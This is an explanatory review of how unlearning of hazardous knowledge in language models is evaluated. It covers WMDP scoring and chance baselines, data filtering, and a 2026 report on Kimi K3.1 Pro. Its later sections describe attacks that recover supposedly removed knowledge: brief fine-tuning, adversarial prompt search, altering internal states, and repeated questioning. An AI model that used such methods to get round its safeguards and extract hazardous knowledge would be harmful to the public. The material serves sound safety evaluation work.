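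None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came close to this baseline. NPO and refusal-based DPO levelled off well above it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved models further from the reference as unlearning continued.

The results were even clearer for image generators. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on pictures in many artistic styles and used four methods to unlearn three painters, one at a time. For images, they estimated FADE from how well each model removed added noise.

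| Model compared with a retrained model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Original model, before unlearning | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| After EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| After ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| After SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| After SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

Every method left the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning. Yet EDiff and ESD succeeded on at least 98% of images by the usual test, which uses a classifier to detect the forgotten style. When Cho and colleagues prompted for a Van Gogh, the retrained models produced images in a consistent but wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, while EDiff and ESD produced images with little style.

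### Does the distance matter for safety?

A large distance from the retrained model can come from safe behaviour. When Cho and colleagues asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the model unlearned with DPO sometimes replied that the subject was outside its knowledge. The retrained models almost never gave this reply, so it increased FADE. Meaningless text and correct statements of the forgotten fact also increase FADE. A safety evaluator needs to distinguish these cases, because only the last reveals what the model was supposed to forget.

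A small distance from the retrained model does not show that the knowledge is gone, either. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the outputs barely differed.

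Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only model. When they then trained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and this second imitator learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two imitators had nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from what the bilingual model's weights still contained. A similar experiment, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills, had the same result.

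Cho and colleagues expect that unlearning methods developed with FADE will be harder to reverse, but they did not test this. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues is evidence against it. They did not calculate FADE, but they trained the imitators to minimise a KL divergence, and reducing it almost to zero did not prevent rapid relearning. Their models were small, and they tested a language rather than hazardous facts, but one such case is enough to show that matching outputs does not always prevent relearning.

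Lee and colleagues also found a better use for the filtered model. Their method, UNDO, takes a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning, partly scrambles its weights with noise, and retrains it to imitate its earlier outputs. They score its robustness by comparing three models after the same relearning attack:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is each model's performance on the forgotten subject. If the attack brings the unlearned model to 60%, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 30%, robustness is 0.75. A score of 0 means UNDO added no robustness beyond ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the UNDO model was as robust as the filtered model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining.

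This score addresses Deeb and Roger's objection to comparing outputs, because it compares the models only after an attack meant to bring out hidden knowledge. It still requires a filtered model. Lee and colleagues had none when they tested UNDO on WMDP with Google's Gemma-2-2B, so they could show that UNDO slowed relearning but not how close it came to filtering. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released two months later would allow that comparison for hazardous biology.

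## What does accuracy near chance show?

Accuracy near 25% on WMDP shows that a model no longer picks the right answers more often than chance, but it is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Many of the biology questions have clues in their answer options, so even models trained without hazardous documents have scored about 40%. An unlearned model that falls to 25% or 30% has probably lost more than the hazardous facts, or has stopped using abilities it still has. Anthropic and Moonshot, which have removed hazardous material from their own training data, report how far a score fell and do not try to reduce it to chance.

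### How WMDP scores a model

Li and colleagues count the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as a model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose a model has learned to refuse and gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the first word of "I can't help with that", and probabilities of 0.012, 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004 to A, B, C and D. The scoring still records A as the answer.

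Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help someone cause harm. They don't think a high score necessarily means a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

The argument about low scores depends on the choice of questions. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, so a model that knows nothing about these components should be of little help in building the whole. This reasoning fails if an attacker needs something the questions barely cover. Li and colleagues make the same objection to developers' private tests, which cover only a few routes to harm. WMDP is much broader but uneven. In the first version, only 21 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were about reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker gathers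 information about a target.

The reasoning also fails if a model gets a low score for some reason other than ignorance.

### The first results

Li and colleagues tested their first unlearning method, CUT, on the first version of WMDP, which had 1,520 biology questions. They applied it to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and compared it with three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages.

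| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| After CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| After SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| After SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| After CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

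CUT clearly did best. The older methods left much higher WMDP scores, and two of them badly damaged the model's general abilities. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it greatly reduced accuracy on two of the 57 subjects, virology and computer security. If all subjects counted equally, a 30-point fall in both would lower the average by only about one point.

WMDP leaves out the most dangerous material, so Li and colleagues also checked whether its scores indicate how much a model knows about that material. While writing the exam, they had removed 122 biology questions containing sensitive information. They gave these questions to both models, before and after CUT. Each model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, and Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

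The check on withheld questions is useful evidence that unlearning extends beyond the published ones. The paper also cites this check as a demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but it does not show that. The withheld questions are multiple-choice questions from the same project, so they may share the public questions' flaws, and answering them is very different from helping someone carry out an attack.

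### How near is near?

A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 25%. The standard error gives the typical size of the difference:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

The standard error of a guessing model's accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of guessing correctly, 0.25, and n is the number of questions. With the 1,273 biology questions in the current version of WMDP, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 22.6% and 27.4%.

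Łucki and colleagues measured an accuracy of 29.9% for a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU. This is 4.9 points, or about four standard errors, above the 25% expected from guessing, though evaluators often describe such a score as near chance. A model that guessed would score this high less than once in 10,000 tests. The RMU model was therefore still using information about the right answers, either from knowledge it retained or from the questions themselves.

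The amount of information is small. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is:

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% in the same tests, which corresponds to knowing the answers to about 669 questions (53%). The RMU model's score corresponds to knowing about 83 (6.5%). A score can therefore be statistically well above chance and still represent a large reduction. Whether the 83 questions matter depends on which ones they are, which an average score does not show.

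The standard error also limits comparisons between methods. Łucki and colleagues measured 29.5% for NPO and 27.9% for DPO, their refusal-trained model. DPO scored two points lower than RMU, but the standard error of the difference between two such scores is 1.8 points if they are treated as independent, so the exam scores are too imprecise to rank the two methods.

Smaller tests are less precise. For the 122 withheld questions, the standard error at chance is 3.9 points, so a guessing model could score from 17% to 33%. A model that had kept a tenth of the sensitive knowledge and guessed the rest would average 32.5%, within that range. The cybersecurity test has plenty of questions, but the original Zephyr-7B scores only 42.9% on it, so there is less knowledge to remove. Łucki and colleagues report their main results on biology because the smaller gap on cybersecurity makes the results more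 volatile.

### Answering without the question

The formula for the share known assumes that a model without the knowledge can only guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that this is far from true of WMDP's biology questions, where always picking the longest option gets 46% right.

To find out how many questions have such clues, O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models only the answer options and asked them to choose. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, at least for Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

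All three models answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing them. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 questions as open to shortcuts and removed them, leaving 868 that they call the robust subset. The table shows how their own models, trained on filtered and unfiltered data, scored on each group.

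| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Removing the shortcut questions brings the filtered models closer to 25%, but it may also remove some good questions. Filtering lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, about twice as much as on the robust ones, so accuracy on them does depend on what a model was trained on. In one shortcut question, about the enzyme that copies an influenza virus's genes, the right option is the longest, but it is also the only one that correctly describes such an enzyme. A model that knows some virology can therefore recognise it without reading the question. The unfiltered model may have done better because it knew more of these facts or because its broader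 training in biology made it better at spotting clues, and the scores cannot separate these explanations.

Even on the robust questions, the filtered models score at least six standard errors above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a cloze test, in which the model sees one answer option at a time. They give it the question followed by one possible answer, record the answer's length-adjusted probability, and repeat this for the other three. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This is close to the calculation behind the truth ratio. They had to drop 197 questions that a model can answer only by seeing all the options, such as those that offer "All of the above", which left 1,076.

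On the cloze test, the filtered models scored about 25%, which is chance level. Most of their advantage over guessing in the ordinary format therefore probably came from comparing options. But the cloze test is harder, and a model might recognise a fact when shown all four options yet fail to pick it out by probability alone. A chance-level cloze score is better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than the same score in the ordinary format, but it isn't proof.

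O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower because filtering had removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 such questions, screened to exclude hazardous topics. Both improved by about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the difference.

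### Reaching chance without ignorance

These results make the lowest WMDP scores look suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained on little of the hazardous material, scored about 40% on the full set. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B is about the same size and was trained on all of it, yet scored 29.9%. Zephyr-7B was the stronger model before unlearning, so a version never trained on the hazardous papers would probably have scored at least 40%.

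The likely reason is that RMU disrupts the model on these questions rather than just removing its knowledge. The noise RMU adds to activations on hazardous text would interfere with recalling facts and with using any clue, including the length of the options. A model in this state can score near 25% for the same reason that a model printing random letters would, so its score is weak evidence of what remains in the weights.

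Refusal training can also lower accuracy to near chance when much of the knowledge remains. Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable letter as the model's answer to detect knowledge behind a refusal, but this did not work for DPO. Training the model to prefer refusals to correct answers also changed which letters were most probable, and accuracy fell to 27.9%. Later attacks restored much of the lost accuracy.

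A model can also choose the same letter for every question. If it always chooses C, it scores 25% on an exam whose right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, however much it knows. An evaluator can detect this by counting how often the model chooses each letter, or by shuffling the options and asking again.

When a model must choose a letter for every question, a score well below 25% is a warning sign that knowledge remains. A model without the relevant knowledge has no way to avoid the right answers. If a model's accuracy is 10%, anyone who crosses out its choice and guesses among the other three options will be right 30% of the time, so its wrong answers contain information about the right ones. If it always ranks the right answer last, choosing its least probable letter gives a perfect score. This warning does not apply to tests that count refusals as wrong, like Doshi and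 Stickland's.

### The retrained model's score or 25%

TOFU and MUSE avoid some of these problems because their target is the score of a reference model trained without the material. On MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter novels, for instance, the target is 28.9 out of 100 rather than zero. WMDP's usual target is 25%, regardless of what such a model would score.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show how much the two targets, chance and the filtered model's score, can differ on the same exam. For a model like theirs, matching the filtered model means scoring about 40% on all the biology questions, 34% on the robust ones and 25%, the same as chance, on the cloze test. These figures would not carry over to other models, since a larger one may be better at exploiting clues.

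A model that gives fewer correct answers about dangerous biology than the filtered model is no less safe, but its lower score can mislead evaluators who use it to decide which method removed more knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking produced lower scores than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better on the cloze test. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice score would have preferred circuit breaking, although the filtered models were far harder to retrain on the missing knowledge.

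### How developers report removal

Anthropic researchers use WMDP without aiming for 25%. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents with a classifier that detects harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. At the threshold they highlight, WMDP accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, and they found no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities.

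They report this 2.9-point difference as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above chance:

share kept = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

The result is 5.8 ÷ 8.7, or 67%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. This adjustment is sensible because no one expects filtering to push accuracy to zero, but the result depends heavily on the 25% baseline. If a model without the hazardous knowledge would score 30% because of clues in the answer options, the same 2.9-point drop would be 78% of the accuracy above that baseline. Measured from zero, it would be 9%.

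WMDP scores also mean little when compared across studies. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, below the 40% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reached on the biology questions, but that doesn't mean it had learned less about weapons. The two teams used different models, and O'Brien and colleagues had enriched their training data with scientific text and exam-style questions. Comparing each filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart avoids this problem.

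Other developers have disclosed less. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted the same year that none of the leading developers who had mentioned such filtering said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result.

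Some researchers avoid exams and their guessing baseline. For GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dual-use abilities, Anthropic measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Rathi and Radford convert a similar measure into the amount of training compute that filtering wasted. Neither measure has a chance-level score that a broken model could reach by guessing. However, both are far removed from actual use, and Anthropic lists the lack of tests on real tasks among GRAM's limitations.

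In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Moonshot had removed security-related material from the later stages of training but kept general coding tasks, and it reported the removal using a test of real tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes this internal test, which uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker.

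A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

Random text will almost never take control of a program, so chance accuracy on such a test is close to zero, and the released model scores far above that. By Anthropic's formula, with chance set at zero instead of 25%, the cuts removed about 10% of the ability. The same result sounds much larger as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

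When Moonshot introduced the model, it said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). That standard concerns how the model ranks against others, not whether it is ignorant of hacking. The version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, and the released version does not. Moonshot can therefore consistently call 81% a success, although a safety evaluator following Li and colleagues would call it a failure to remove the ability.

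The success rate rose by 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to the version without cuts, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points without the security material. Unless Moonshot's filter missed a great deal, most of the improvement came from training in general programming, which the company wanted to keep. This may explain why removing data had so little effect. Maier notes that Moonshot had traced the growth of hacking ability to security content in its training data, but by this comparison that content accounts for only about a sixth of the growth.

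In 2024, Li and colleagues could reasonably caution that a model with a high score might know the facts in their cybersecurity questions but be unable to put them together. That caution is less reassuring now that Kimi K3.1 Pro can turn source code and a hint into a working exploit on four tasks out of five. A multiple-choice exam on hacking would not show whether it could do so.

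## Why do safety evaluators try to recover knowledge before judging it removed?

Safety evaluators attack an unlearned model because a low score on direct questions doesn't show whether other methods could recover the knowledge. Someone seeking dangerous information can try many methods and needs only one to work. In experiments since 2024, models with nearly equal accuracy before an attack have differed widely afterwards, and some have regained everything they seemed to have lost. Critics reply that some attacks teach a model the answers instead of revealing knowledge it retained. Evaluators can use controls to address much of this objection, but no control can establish when they have tried enough attacks.

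### One working route is enough

An average score suits users who are not trying to extract anything. For them, Deeb and Roger consider it enough to ask the model directly and count how often it reveals the information. An attacker, however, can choose the most effective method. If nine attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and a tenth raises it to 64%, the average is 28.9%, which looks close to chance, but an attacker will use the tenth method and get 64%.

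Łucki and colleagues therefore judge a model by the attack that recovers most:

worst-case score = maximum over a in A of accuracy(M under a)

M is the unlearned model, and A is the set of permitted attacks, which excludes training on data that would teach the target knowledge. Without this limit every model would fail, because training on enough virology papers would teach any model virology.

In an appendix, they explain why it isn't enough for an unlearned model to match a retrained one. A language model can memorise so much that its outputs show no sign of knowledge an attacker could still retrieve from its weights. For the same reason, they leave out ECO, which had the best WMDP results at the time. ECO puts a detector in front of an unchanged model and corrupts hazardous prompts, so all the knowledge stays in the weights.

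Deeb and Roger define removal more exactly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed that fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those it would have produced had the year been 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and Y is the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger estimate it with attacks: if a model gives answers that nobody could guess and the attack did not supply, its weights must have held them.

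The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high. If a model guesses on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and an evaluator runs six attacks with independent results, the best score will average about 26.5%. A rise of a point or two is therefore not evidence of recovery.

### What each kind of attack can show

| Kind of attack | What success shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Someone can draw the knowledge out through the model's normal input | The prompt may contain hints |
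| Reading internal states | The model still works out the answer, even if it does not give it | Misses knowledge in the weights that the model is not using |
| Altering internal states | The weights still hold the knowledge | Requires access that customers of a private model do not have |
| Brief further training | The knowledge returns with little effort | The training may teach it |

Some prompt attacks also need access to the weights, because they use the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording.

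Li and colleagues tried three of these approaches on CUT, their first unlearning method. Their linear probes, trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, did only slightly better than guessing at every layer of both models. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that CUT does more than hide knowledge.

One prompt attack used one question per subject, worded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. An automated search for text to add to the prompt overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end processor.

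Further training gave the opposite result. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned version of Mistral-7B on cybersecurity text, its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned. The text came from the retain set according to the paper's description, but from the forget set according to a caption. Text from the forget set could have taught the model the answers again. In either case, Li and colleagues accepted that CUT does not protect a model whose weights are public.

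### Three models that looked alike

Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU, NPO and refusal-trained DPO versions of Zephyr-7B, which had almost the same accuracy on the biology questions beforehand. The share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores is:

recovered share = (accuracy after attack − accuracy before) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy before)

The original model scored 64.4%. The table gives each model's highest score in the main results, then its score after training on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology.

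| Model | Before attack | Highest score in main results | Recovered share | After ten retain-set examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 61.6% | 92% |

All three models fully regained their lost accuracy with 1,000 retain-set examples. They all failed the worst-case criterion, and the two unlearning methods did no better on it than ordinary refusal training.

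In the main results, DPO and NPO scored highest after training on five examples from the forget set. The researchers' own criterion strictly excludes this attack, because forget-set text can teach hazardous knowledge. The retain-set results are better evidence, and for NPO they are also higher. An evaluator who took 47.4% as NPO's worst case would have underestimated it by at least five points.

The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. When Łucki and colleagues read answers from internal states, RMU looked safest, with 31.8% accuracy compared with 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO. When they altered internal states, RMU was the weakest of the three and regained its full original accuracy. Li and colleagues' probes could therefore find almost nothing in a model even if its weights still contained the answers.

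The WMDP prompt attack could also miss knowledge that remained in the model, because the noise that RMU adds to activations disrupts the standard automated search for prompts. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and found a single piece of text that raised accuracy across the biology questions to 53.9%. They argue that evaluators should adapt attacks to each defence, as security researchers do.

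Higher accuracy did not always make the model useful to an attacker. Some of the best prompts restored most of RMU's exam score but left it unable to hold a conversation. Others let it converse, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

On cybersecurity questions, the same calculation gives a recovered share of 95% for RMU, 74% for NPO and 71% for DPO, so NPO no longer has an advantage over refusal training. However, the original model scored only 42.6% on these questions, so the shares are based on small differences in score.

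### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger trained each unlearned model on four groups of 157 unrelated facts and tested it on a fifth, so that the training would not teach it the answers. One set of facts paired twentieth-century events with their years, and another drew on MMLU. For WMDP, they kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, because many of the others might have relied on the same facts.

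They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. Giving the original model the same recovery training is a good control, because that training might make any model better at taking tests.

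The recovery rate is easy to misread because it is a ratio of two accuracies, and guessing alone produces a substantial score. If the original model reached 65% accuracy, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 57%, or 80% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

The results changed when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, and guessing would give at least 25%. TOFU and MUSE also plant material by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge learned in the original training. The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one dataset, and the attack did recover the birthdays in an earlier draft, when the list had a few duplicate names.

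### Recovery from public articles

An attacker is unlikely to have a sample of the forget set but can easily find general articles on the same subject. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small training set from such articles and from general paragraphs that a GPT model wrote. They checked that the set did not directly answer any test question. They asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10.

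The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, reduced this to between 1.06 and 2.19. After the extra training, the averages were between 4.97 and 6.20. Three of the five models scored slightly above the original, perhaps because the original sometimes withheld information on dangerous questions and the training made the models more likely to answer. Comparing them with an original model that had received the same training would have tested this.

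Hu and colleagues used a simpler experiment to test how retraining on related text restores what a model has forgotten. They had a model memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it forget them, and then trained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". If the lists had contained the pair seven times, the longest retraining made the model produce "Mark" every time, although the new text never included it. Retraining never recovered a pair that had appeared only once. The results also depended on how the retraining text related to the forgotten lists. Training on lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of cases, and training on gibberish did so in 9%.

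Researchers have also tested recovery on copyrighted text. A model that had memorised part of a Harry Potter novel was made to unlearn it, after which its ROUGE-L scores, which measure text overlap, were between 0.01 and 0.23, depending on the method. Training on general facts about three characters raised the scores to between 0.44 and 0.78, compared with 0.84 before unlearning. Compliance evaluators therefore also have reason to attack their models, and they can calculate a text-overlap score as easily after an attack as before it.

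### Asking again

Some models give up forgotten knowledge without a sophisticated attack. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, asked unlearned models WMDP biology questions and then challenged their answers. In one test they told a model when it was wrong, ruled out the option it had chosen and asked again. Under these rules, guessing gives a total score of 50%:

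25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%

After NPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.9% on its first attempt. When told that an answer was wrong, it got 60% of its second attempts right, where guessing would give 33%, for a total of 70% across both attempts. That is clear evidence of remaining knowledge, but the feedback helped, and an attacker who does not know the answer could not give that feedback.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because the user only asks the model to reconsider, without saying whether the answer was right. The same NPO model's accuracy rose to 47.8%, recovering 54% of what it had lost. With Zephyr-7B, however, NPO scored about 25% both times, so the effect depends on the underlying model.

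Neither RMU model gained from reconsidering its answers. Pan and Wang suspect that this reflects rigidity more than deeper erasure. Even when told that an answer was wrong, the Llama RMU model changed only 18% of its wrong answers, whereas the original model changed nearly all of them.

### The strongest of several attacks

Diamant and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark includes Max-JB, a model's highest accuracy under three prompt attacks. One attack is an automated search that uses the model's weights, and the other two use only conversation. The table shows their biology results. The recovered shares are calculated from the models' original scores, which were 69.1% for Llama-3-8B and 65.9% for Zephyr-7B. OrthoGrad is a method that adjusts each unlearning step to avoid interfering with the retain set.

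| Method | Llama-3-8B: before, then Max-JB | Recovered share | Zephyr-7B: before, then Max-JB | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0%, 28.1% | 7% | 31.7%, 36.4% | 14% |
| ELM | 33.2%, 49.1% | 44% | 26.6%, 54.1% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5%, 54.2% | 62% | 25.3%, 51.7% | 65% |
| SimNPO | 26.1%, 60.1% | 79% | 45.6%, 41.4% | None |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4%, 62.5% | 84% | 30.7%, 47.4% | 47% |

RMU and SimNPO looked equally successful on Llama-3-8B before the attacks, but under attack SimNPO regained most of its accuracy while RMU regained hardly any. On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO scored lower under attack than on direct questions. Max-JB leaves out the score on direct questions, so it can understate what an ordinary user would get. Evaluators should include direct questions among the attacks.

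Max-JB also omits some of the team's own results. When the team placed ordinary school and college biology questions, with answers, before each test question, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored 55.8%, slightly above its Max-JB score.

RMU's good results here conflict with the earlier ones. Both teams attacked the same public RMU model with the same type of automated prompt search, yet Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% and Diamant and colleagues only 36.4%. Diamant and colleagues also did not train the models further or alter their internal states, methods that had almost completely undone RMU in the earlier tests. RMU's apparent strength on Llama-3-8B may partly reflect damage to the model, since accuracy on safe questions close to the hazardous topics fell from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

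The results are more encouraging for models whose weights a company keeps private. On Llama-3-8B, nearly all the recovery came from the attack that needs the weights, while the two conversational attacks left biology accuracy at about 25%. ELM on Zephyr-7B was an exception, because its Max-JB came from a conversational attack.

### Teaching or revealing?

An attack is evidence of remaining knowledge only if it did not supply that knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many attacks do supply it. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before those authors were invented, on some of the questions. Its accuracy on the others rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of the authors to recover, so it must have learned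 from patterns in the questions.

This is a serious problem for attacks that train on hundreds of similar questions, but it cannot easily explain recovery from ten examples. After training on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model in Łucki and colleagues' experiment answered about 400 more questions correctly. If the examples had taught the model those answers, each would have had to teach about 40, on topics that the retain set deliberately avoids. In discussing this experiment, Feng and colleagues mistakenly attribute a score of 62.4% to five retain-set examples instead of five forget-set examples.

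Deeb and Roger offer another answer by testing on held-out facts. They checked a model that had never seen their invented birthdays and found that learning some of them helped it little with the rest. This control is harder to apply to skills such as programming, because practice on one task helps with others.

Feng and colleagues argue that prompts can also supply knowledge. They calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can carry some 1,500 bits of information. Specifying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so a prompt could in principle contain them, though the calculation doesn't show that it does. Łucki and colleagues developed their prompt on six questions, so the search had no direct access to the answers to the others.

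Feng and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive than the calculation. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to develop a prompt on that copy. The prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not undergone any unlearning. The prompt may have carried information from the copy, or it may have helped the original model use knowledge it already had. Either way, a rise in accuracy under attack does not always mean that the attack has reversed the unlearning, so evaluators should run the same attack on the original model.

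Diamant and colleagues found a clearer case of an attack teaching the answer. They had one language model write prompts for another, and the attacking model sometimes stated the answer in the introduction to its prompt. They could filter out direct answers but not subtler hints, so they dropped the attack.

Models can also use clues in the exam to answer some questions without hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on WMDP biology despite little training on hazardous material, so an attack that raises a model's score from 30% to 40% may only have restored its ability to use those clues. The exact threshold will vary between models. By this standard, RMU's score of 36.4% in Diamant and colleagues' tests is ambiguous, but scores above 50% are much harder to explain without hazardous knowledge.

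The answer format also affects how much knowledge appears to return. Feng and colleagues report 53.9% for the adapted prompt attack when they scored the most probable letter, but 26.3% when they judged the answer the model wrote. Fine-tuning likewise restored NPO's choice of letters but not its preference for the text of the right answers. Hu and colleagues could restore RMU's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions, so the case against RMU depends heavily on multiple-choice results. For gradient ascent and NPO, their free-text results are stronger evidence that usable knowledge came back.

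One test from research on memorisation limits how much a prompt can supply. The adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a text with the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it:

compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest successful prompt

A ratio above 1 means the model produced more text than the evaluator put in. Feng and colleagues recommend such tests as a demanding standard. Unlearning has failed if the model still has a text memorised afterwards, but a low ratio proves little because a model can know a fact without having memorised a sentence about it.

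### How much effort is enough?

An attack's result depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. A team with less time might have called the defence a success. Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators state how much information an attack may add, so that others can compare results, though they admit that current ways of measuring this are rough.

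Even extensive testing covers only the attacks that someone has thought of, so the highest score in a set of attacks is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. One success, with proper controls, shows that knowledge remains, but the next attempt might still work however many have failed. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit in their own method, since training on some facts might not reveal the others if each fact were hidden in a different way.

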